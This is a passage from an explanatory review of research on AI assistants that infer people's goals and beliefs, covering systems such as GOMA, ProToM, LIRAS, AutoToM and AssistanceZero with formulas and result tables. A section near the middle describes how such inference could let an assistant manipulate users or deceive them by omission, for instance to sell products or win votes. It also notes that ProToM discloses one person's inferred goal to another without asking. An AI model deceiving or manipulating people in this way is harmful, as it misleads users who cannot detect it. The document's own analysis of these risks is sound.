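The experiments ranged from 120 combinations, which took 0.1 seconds per move, to 5,940, which took 20 seconds. At the slower rate, 20 worlds would take about seven minutes per move. A real kitchen has far more than 20 possible arrangements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't scale readily to large sets of beliefs. They suggest sampling some of the combinations, or considering only beliefs relevant to what the person is doing. They wrote the puzzle's rules by hand, but LIRAS, a later system, uses a language model for this.

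Even with this much computation, LaBToM represents the player's initial beliefs only coarsely. With three units, the player's starting probability for any claim can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. "Might" needs one unit, while "likely", "believes" and "must" all need three, so LaBToM can't distinguish a player who initially thought something likely from one who was certain of it. The fitted thresholds are therefore poor evidence about what these words mean to people. Ten units would allow finer distinctions but raise the number of candidate beliefs for six worlds from 56 to 3,003.

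### Telling people what they need to know

LaBToM is limited to observation, but an assistant also has to decide which beliefs are worth talking about. People seem to choose those that explain behaviour. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025), 41 people watched a player and ranked three plausible sentences about the player's beliefs by how natural each would be to say. The researchers fitted two measures to these rankings. A measure of whether the belief had caused the player's latest moves had a correlation of 0.81 with the rankings, compared with 0.36 for a measure of how probable the sentence was.

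GOMA, short for goal-oriented mental alignment, uses a similar idea to decide when to speak. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, designed it for an assistant and a person who each see only part of their surroundings. It doesn't use LaBToM, but it also keeps a set of guesses about what the person believes. For each fact it is nearly certain of, it predicts what the person would do with and without that fact:

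value of telling = difference between the two predictions − cost of speaking

GOMA measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. Staying silent has a value of zero, and GOMA picks the option with the highest value. It uses the same method to decide whether to ask a question, by predicting how the answer might change its own plan.

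Suppose a person who needs plates would look in the fridge with probability 0.8 and on the coffee table with probability 0.2. If told that the plates are on the coffee table, they would look there with probability 0.95. The divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.2) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.8), or about 1.34. If the penalty for speaking is 0.5, the message has a value of 0.84 and GOMA sends it. Telling the same person where the salmon is would not change these probabilities, so that message has a value of −0.5 and GOMA doesn't send it. In one of the real test scenarios, the assistant watched the person open the fridge and told them that the plates were on the coffee table.

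The formula measures how much a message would change the person's plan, not whether the new plan is better. This usually works because true information about where things are tends to help. But if the assistant is confident and wrong, the formula will favour a message that sends the person to the wrong place.

The researchers tested GOMA with a simulated partner in VirtualHome and in Overcooked, a cooking game in which the two cooks worked in separate rooms and finished food went cold. "Speedup" is relative to one person working alone, so part of it comes from having a second worker.

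| | Overcooked | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 4 recipes, 10 runs each | 25 scenarios, 3 runs each |
| Average steps with GOMA | 46.76 | 20.08 |
| Speedup over one person | 44.6% | 55.8% |

The Overcooked results are better evidence that GOMA chooses its messages well. The score adds up steps, messages and cold food, so lower is better. GOMA scored 58.1, and an assistant that never spoke scored 65.1. An assistant that reported every finished step and regularly asked for updates did worse than the silent one, scoring 72.0.

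In VirtualHome the researchers also tried CoELA, an assistant built on a language model. It mostly reported progress on its own part of the job and didn't mention when it had seen things the person needed. Twelve people then worked with each assistant once. They were fastest with GOMA and rated it highest on all four questions. They thought only GOMA understood their goal, although CoELA inferred goals by the same method. People apparently judged an assistant's understanding by what it told them. When an assistant kept mentioning irrelevant objects, they stopped paying attention to it.

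### Advising two people at once

GOMA helps one person with one goal. *ProToM* (Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues, including Ying, 2026) describes a system that watches two people with different goals and suggests ways for one to help the other. The system infers both goals by inverse planning, then works out how many steps each possible suggestion would save the pair in total, averaged over the goals they might have.

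For example, passing an onion might take Alice 3 steps and save Bob 10 if he is making an onion dish. If there is a 0.8 probability that he is, the suggestion saves 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 3 = 5 steps on average. ProToM makes the best suggestion if it would save enough steps and the person probably wouldn't have done it anyway. It also uses a template to give a reason, such as "Bob seems to be making this dish and can't reach the onion."

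Bortoletto and colleagues tested ProToM with simulated players in 20 scenarios of Doors, Keys and Gems and 21 of Overcooked. About a third of the scenarios required no advice. Both players always reached their goals with ProToM, and they finished faster than with any of the language models tested.

| | Success | Speedup over no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doors, Keys and Gems: ProToM | 100% | 52% |
| Doors, Keys and Gems: o3 | 95% | 16% |
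| Overcooked: ProToM | 100% | 117% |
| Overcooked: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 20% |

The language models chose from the same suggestions as ProToM, but they received the game as a picture with a list of recent moves, while ProToM had the game's exact state and a planner with the rules built in. Some of the models' mistakes were about where things were.

Eighteen people, in nine pairs, then played Overcooked. Pairs succeeded in every trial with ProToM and in 66 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, whose advice made them slower than no advice. GPT-4o had not been the strongest language model in the simulations, but the researchers chose it because o3 took an average of 49 seconds at each step, too long for people to wait. Advice would help in every scenario in the human study, so the study doesn't show whether ProToM stays quiet when real people don't need advice.

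### Could the same inferences serve manipulation?

To correct someone's false belief, an assistant has to predict how a message will change what they do, and a manipulator has to make the same prediction. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, raised this problem for language models. Street expects theory of mind to help them work out what users mean by vague requests, but warns that it could also help them deceive people, for example to sell products or win votes. A system can deceive by leaving something out, and the user may have no way to notice. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) reports that GPT-4 outperformed the average person on its tests, and also warns of manipulation and calls for technical guardrails.

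GOMA works towards the goal it infers the person has, and it can state only facts it rates as nearly certain, so it cannot choose a lie. Both protections depend on choices its designers made. The formula rewards any large change in the person's plan, so someone who gave the assistant a different goal and added false statements to its list could use much of the same method to mislead people. GOMA can also leave out facts the person would want to know, because the calculation gives no value to a fact that wouldn't change how they set the table.

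ProToM explains its advice, and people can refuse it. In the human study they ignored five of its messages and ten of GPT-4o's. It doesn't choose its explanations to persuade, because it assumes that people will follow its advice and fills in the template afterwards. But it counts only the total number of steps, so it may ask one person to lose time for another's benefit. The explanation describes the other person's need but doesn't mention the time the helper may lose. ProToM also reveals one person's inferred goal to the other without asking either of them.

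Because the model is explicit, an auditor can see which goal the assistant is pursuing and which messages it considered but rejected, including true ones. The user sees only the message it sent. A company that wanted to manipulate its users could edit the goal just as easily, so users' protection depends on who controls the system and whether anyone else may inspect it. Neither GOMA's tests nor ProToM's included an assistant with a reason to mislead.

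## 2025 to 2026: language models that build the model, and the question of scale

CLIPS chose among at most 12 goals, and LaBToM took 20 seconds per move to consider nine arrangements of keys. Experts had written the rules of each puzzle by hand. People in a real kitchen could have far too many goals to check one by one, and nobody could write a model in advance for every situation. Ying's group had acknowledged both problems in 2023. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoToM* that such handcrafted models can't generalise from one setting to another.

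### Suggesting goals instead of listing them

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) increased the number of possible goals. Earlier versions of Block Words, a puzzle in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, gave observers a list of 5 to 20 words. In this version, the player could be spelling any English word of three to eight letters, which left between 145 and 807 candidates, depending on the blocks.

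Their method extends SIPS. After each move, a simple statistical model of spelling suggests a few words that would complete what the player has stacked so far, and inverse planning tests them. If the blocks spell "ink", the spelling model may suggest "pink". If the player then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the player would have to take the T off again to use the P. Each suggestion gets a weight:

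weight = P(word) × P(moves | word) ÷ P(suggesting the word)

The division stops a word from gaining weight just because the spelling model suggests it often. The method carries a fixed number of words, sometimes as few as two, forward to the next move.

The method was about as accurate as exact inference over the whole list and took a fraction of the computation. Its accuracy was low in absolute terms. On average it gave the true word a probability of 0.15 to 0.18, partly because many words fit the first few moves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared its guesses with those of 100 people, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The method scored up to 0.35, exact inference 0.31, and the spelling model without inverse planning at most 0.32. Two groups of people scored 0.44 when compared with each other.

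Spelling is a convenient case because word frequencies are easy to collect. In a kitchen, the method would need to know which smaller goals go together, such as boiling water and adding tea. The researchers suggest extracting this knowledge from language models, though they still wrote the rules of block stacking by hand.

### How LIRAS writes its own model

In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write the rules of an obstacle course by translating a written description into code, and then ran inverse planning on the code. Across 18 scenarios, NIPE's inferences correlated with people's judgements at 0.927, compared with 0.658 for GPT-4 answering directly and 0.100 for GPT-3.5. In one scenario, Alice walks four steps south, past a silver trophy at three steps and towards a bronze one at five. People thought she wanted the bronze,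 and NIPE inferred the same, but both language models rated the silver as more likely. GPT-4's answers also had almost no correlation with people's judgements when keys opened only doors of a different colour.

NIPE worked for one kind of game, and its designers had written the program that generated the maps. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS (language-informed rational agent synthesis), which is more general and also accepts images. LIRAS is built around Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model. It might have to explain, for example, why a student walks around a building, sees the food truck parked behind it, and turns back.

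Gemini first turns the written description into a program that lists the objects and what each action requires and changes. The program might let the student step onto a path but not into a building. If the program doesn't run, LIRAS generates another.

Gemini then writes a model of the student that covers which trucks they might prefer, what they can see, what they might believe about the hidden truck, and how much effort each step takes. The model includes only what the situation requires, so if the student could see every truck, it would not need to include beliefs about where the trucks are.

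Next, Gemini reads the pictures one grid square at a time, and LIRAS works out the student's moves from the changes between them.

In the last step, an inference program rather than a language model lists every combination of goal, preference, effort and belief, and reweights them after each move, assuming that the student is Boltzmann-rational. If the student turns back on seeing the truck, the program gives more weight to combinations in which the student hoped to find a different truck there.

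This is the division of labour between language model and program that Tenenbaum recommends.

### LIRAS against o3

Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on two established psychology experiments and five versions of Doors, Keys and Gems. In the second psychology experiment, an astronaut crosses different terrains and may pick up packages on the way. The observer judges how hard each terrain is to cross and how much the astronaut wants each package. The comparison models included OpenAI's o3, then a leading reasoning model. The table gives correlations with people's average judgements. In the "No inference" column, Gemini wrote the same programs as in LIRAS but then answered the questions itself.

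| | LIRAS | o3 | No inference | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Food trucks: preferences | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| Keys: standard rules | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Keys: two needed per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
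| Keys: reusable | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Keys: open other colours only | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.12 |
| Keys: two players | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.11 |

LIRAS averaged 0.77 over the nine rows, and o3 averaged 0.63. o3 scored slightly higher in three rows, by margins well within the statistical uncertainty. LIRAS had little room to improve in the key puzzles, because the ratings from two halves of the participants correlated at only 0.73 to 0.80.

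o3 missed the effect of making keys reusable. In one puzzle, a player turns right, towards a blue key. If each key works only once, gem B is the most likely goal, since a player who wanted any other gem would have gone for a closer key on the left. If keys are reusable, the key on the right can open both doors protecting gem A, so people and LIRAS rated A and B about equally likely, but o3 still favoured B.

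The "No inference" column suggests that writing the program isn't enough. On the food-truck and astronaut tasks, Gemini did about as badly with its program as without it. The program helped in four of the five key puzzles, but Gemini still did much worse than LIRAS. Ying and colleagues ran this test only with Gemini, so the results don't show whether a stronger language model would also need the inference program.

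Stronger models have been catching up quickly. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, averaged 0.14 on the same nine rows. o3, released eleven months later, closed most of the gap to LIRAS. But o3 is now more than a year and a half old, so these results can't show whether LIRAS would still be ahead of a current model.

LIRAS also works only on grids and handles competition between people poorly. It needs someone to spell out the rules, including obvious ones such as that people can't walk through buildings, and the researchers also gave it a list of the possible actions. It still checks every combination of goals and beliefs, so it would need something like the Block Words method to handle a large number of them.

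The more serious concern for alignment is that a language model now writes the part that a programmer was supposed to be able to trust. LIRAS checks that the program runs, but a program with the wrong rules can still run. Ying and colleagues found invented details in some of Gemini's output. A person can still read and correct the program, which is an advantage over o3, but would have to do so for every new situation.

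### Language models that weigh the hypotheses themselves

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) presents thought-tracing, a method that keeps the hypotheses but doesn't use a program. Ying, Xuan and Tenenbaum are among the co-authors. A language model reads a story, works out what a character has seen, and writes four guesses in plain English about what the character is thinking. Each time the character acts, the model rates how likely that action would be under each guess, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The method drops guesses that explain the actions poorly, and the model adds a summary of the rest to the story before answering questions about it.

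The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions. ParaphrasedToMi is about what characters in short stories believe, and MMToM-QA is about people searching for things at home.

| | ParaphrasedToMi | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 67.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o with thought-tracing | 76.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o with both | 74.3 | 69.0 |
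| o1, high effort | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 68.3 | 49.0 |

Thought-tracing made GPT-4o competitive with models trained to reason, though o1 and o3-mini did better on MMToM-QA. On ParaphrasedToMi, those reasoning models were oddly weak when a character's belief was correct. At high effort, o1 answered 97 per cent of questions correctly when the character was mistaken, but only 49 per cent when the character was right. An assistant with this bias could correct people who already know the facts.

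Thought-tracing made a different mistake. When a person kept coming across an object but searched elsewhere, the language models often inferred that the person was looking for that object. A model that plans would infer the opposite, since someone who wanted the object would have picked it up. Kim and colleagues accept that explicit models are still more reliable in closed worlds, where the possibilities are known.

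AutoToM keeps more of the mathematics. A language model suggests possible values for each mental state and estimates the probabilities that link beliefs, goals and actions, and Bayes' rule combines them. AutoToM also chooses how complicated its model of the person should be, by giving each version a score:

score = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of mental states in the model)

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely, and α is the penalty for each extra mental state. Suppose a model with goals alone leaves two answers at even odds, for an entropy of 0.69. Adding beliefs moves the odds to 90 to 10 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. With α = 0.1, the drop of 0.36 exceeds the penalty, so AutoToM keeps the beliefs. Zhang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on several theory-of-mind benchmarks. But the score rises with confidence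 whether or not the answer is right, so AutoToM would also keep an addition that made it confidently wrong.

Both methods support the idea that a system should keep several hypotheses about a person and reweight them as evidence comes in, but they weaken the claim that it needs an explicit planner to do so. A user can read the hypotheses, but a language model estimates their probabilities, so there is no planner to check.

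### Teaching a language model to update its beliefs

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used explicit inference only during training. In each of the five rounds of their main task, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. There were only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a program could apply Bayes' rule exactly, and after five rounds it picked the user's flight 81 per cent of the time. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored 37 per cent after both the first round and the last, while guessing would score 33 per cent.

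The researchers then trained Gemma to copy the program's recommendations, including its early mistakes, and Gemma's final score rose to 76 per cent. Training it on the correct answers raised the score only to 61 per cent. Apparently, Gemma could learn from the program's guesses, but not from the correct answers, how much weight to give limited evidence.

Gemma also did better on a task for which nobody had written a Bayesian program. After training only on flights, it chose the right product in a simulated online shop 73 per cent of the time, up from 54. This is the strongest evidence here against the need to run an explicit model, because if a language model can learn the method in a simple setting and apply it in a more complex one, nobody has to write a program for the complex one.

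With 500 real people choosing flights, the trained language models did better than the Bayesian program itself. The program evaluated each set of preferences by whether it was compatible with the user's choice, so it did worse when people's choices didn't match the preferences they had stated. CLIPS and LIRAS allow for some human mistakes, so the result is stronger evidence against this program than against explicit models in general.

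Qiu and colleagues also found some support for combining the two. They asked the language models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and had a separate program choose a flight from those ratings. This generally worked better than asking the models for a recommendation directly. They note that such hybrids are easier to interpret but only work where someone can write down the structure of the problem.

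### An assistance game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Unlike CLIPS, none of these systems acts alongside a person over many steps. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to do this in an assistance game based on Minecraft. A person builds a house from blocks while the assistant, which can't see the plan, tries to help. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

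AssistanceZero predicts what kind of block belongs in each of the 1,100 positions on the grid, so it doesn't have to list the houses. It also predicts the person's next action. A search procedure uses both predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing one, much as a chess program does. The network learns by playing with a simulated person built from recordings of five real people.

They also tried PPO, a standard learning algorithm that had to learn what the person wanted and how to help at the same time. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build very little. Even with extra help, it built only 7 per cent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27 per cent. This supports Ying and Xuan's view that an assistant should infer the goal separately from choosing its actions.

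In a second comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to imitate an expert human helper, as companies do in an early stage of training language models. The simulated person needed 241 actions to build most of the house with that assistant, compared with 245 alone and 179 with AssistanceZero. Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They were impressed that when they broke a wrongly placed block, AssistanceZero would remove others like it.

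These results weaken the scaling objection to assistance games but strengthen it against CLIPS, which needs a list of goals and hand-written rules. AssistanceZero is less transparent, though. An auditor could look up its prediction for any block, but if it gave brick and wood even odds everywhere, the auditor couldn't tell whether it was predicting a house of one material or a mix of both. The trained network also performed just as well with the search turned off, so it doesn't need to plan explicitly when it acts.

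AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to play well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes it as effective in practice but notes that finding the best pair of strategies is intractable in general. Laidlaw and colleagues have proposed, but not tested, a similar way to train language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it.

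### When another person's mind is worth inferring

All these methods assume that inferring what someone wants is worth the effort. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked when people think the effort is worthwhile. In their game, a player must reach a treasure chest that may be behind a barrier, and one of several wizards has the amulet that opens the barrier. The player can search for the right wizard, losing 3 points per step and 5 per wizard, or lose 1 point to watch another character take a step. An expert character knows which wizard to visit but may want a different chest.

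The model compares the cost of searching now with the expected cost of watching first:

cost of watching = sum over hypotheses of P(hypothesis) × (cost of the steps watched + cost of the search that remains)

Suppose the player would lose 40 points by searching now. If the expert needs the same amulet, the player will find the wizard after watching for four steps and then lose 25 points travelling, for a total loss of 29. If the expert doesn't need it, the player will watch for three steps and still have to search, for a total loss of 43. When the probability that the expert needs the amulet is 0.7, watching loses an average of 0.7 × 29 + 0.3 × 43 = 33.2 points, so the player should watch. At a probability of 0.2, the average loss is 40.2, so the player should start searching.

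The researchers ran four experiments, with 298 people after exclusions. The "without costs" version infers goals and beliefs but ignores whether watching is worthwhile. The "without minds" version considers whether watching is worthwhile but infers nothing about the other character. The numbers are correlations with how many steps people chose to watch.

| Experiment | Full model | Without costs | Without minds |
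|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, one chest | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| One expert, three chests | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Two experts: first | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Two experts: second | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Expert and novice: expert | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Expert and novice: novice | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

These correlations are better evidence than LaBToM's, because the researchers set the model's parameters in advance rather than fitting them to people's choices. The last experiment also rules out the possibility that people simply trusted experts. When there were few wizards and the novice stood close to one, people preferred to watch the novice, whose next move would show whether that wizard had the amulet. With many wizards, they preferred to watch the expert. People still watched more than the model predicted, perhaps because they were curious or wanted to be sure.

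An assistant could use the same comparison to decide how long to watch someone before helping, but this wouldn't save much computation. The points account for watching and moving, but not for inference. To decide whether watching is worthwhile, the model has to simulate what the other character would do under each hypothesis, and Ying and colleagues computed the probabilities for every path beforehand. An assistant in a large world would need a way to tell, with less computation, when a person's goals and beliefs are worth working out.

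The study is also about people learning for their own benefit. The player watches the expert to get a treasure, and it doesn't matter to the player whether the expert succeeds. An assistant that watches too little may do the wrong thing to someone else, and the model has no term for that. The model also leaves out communication, teaching, and what people learn about one another over repeated meetings.
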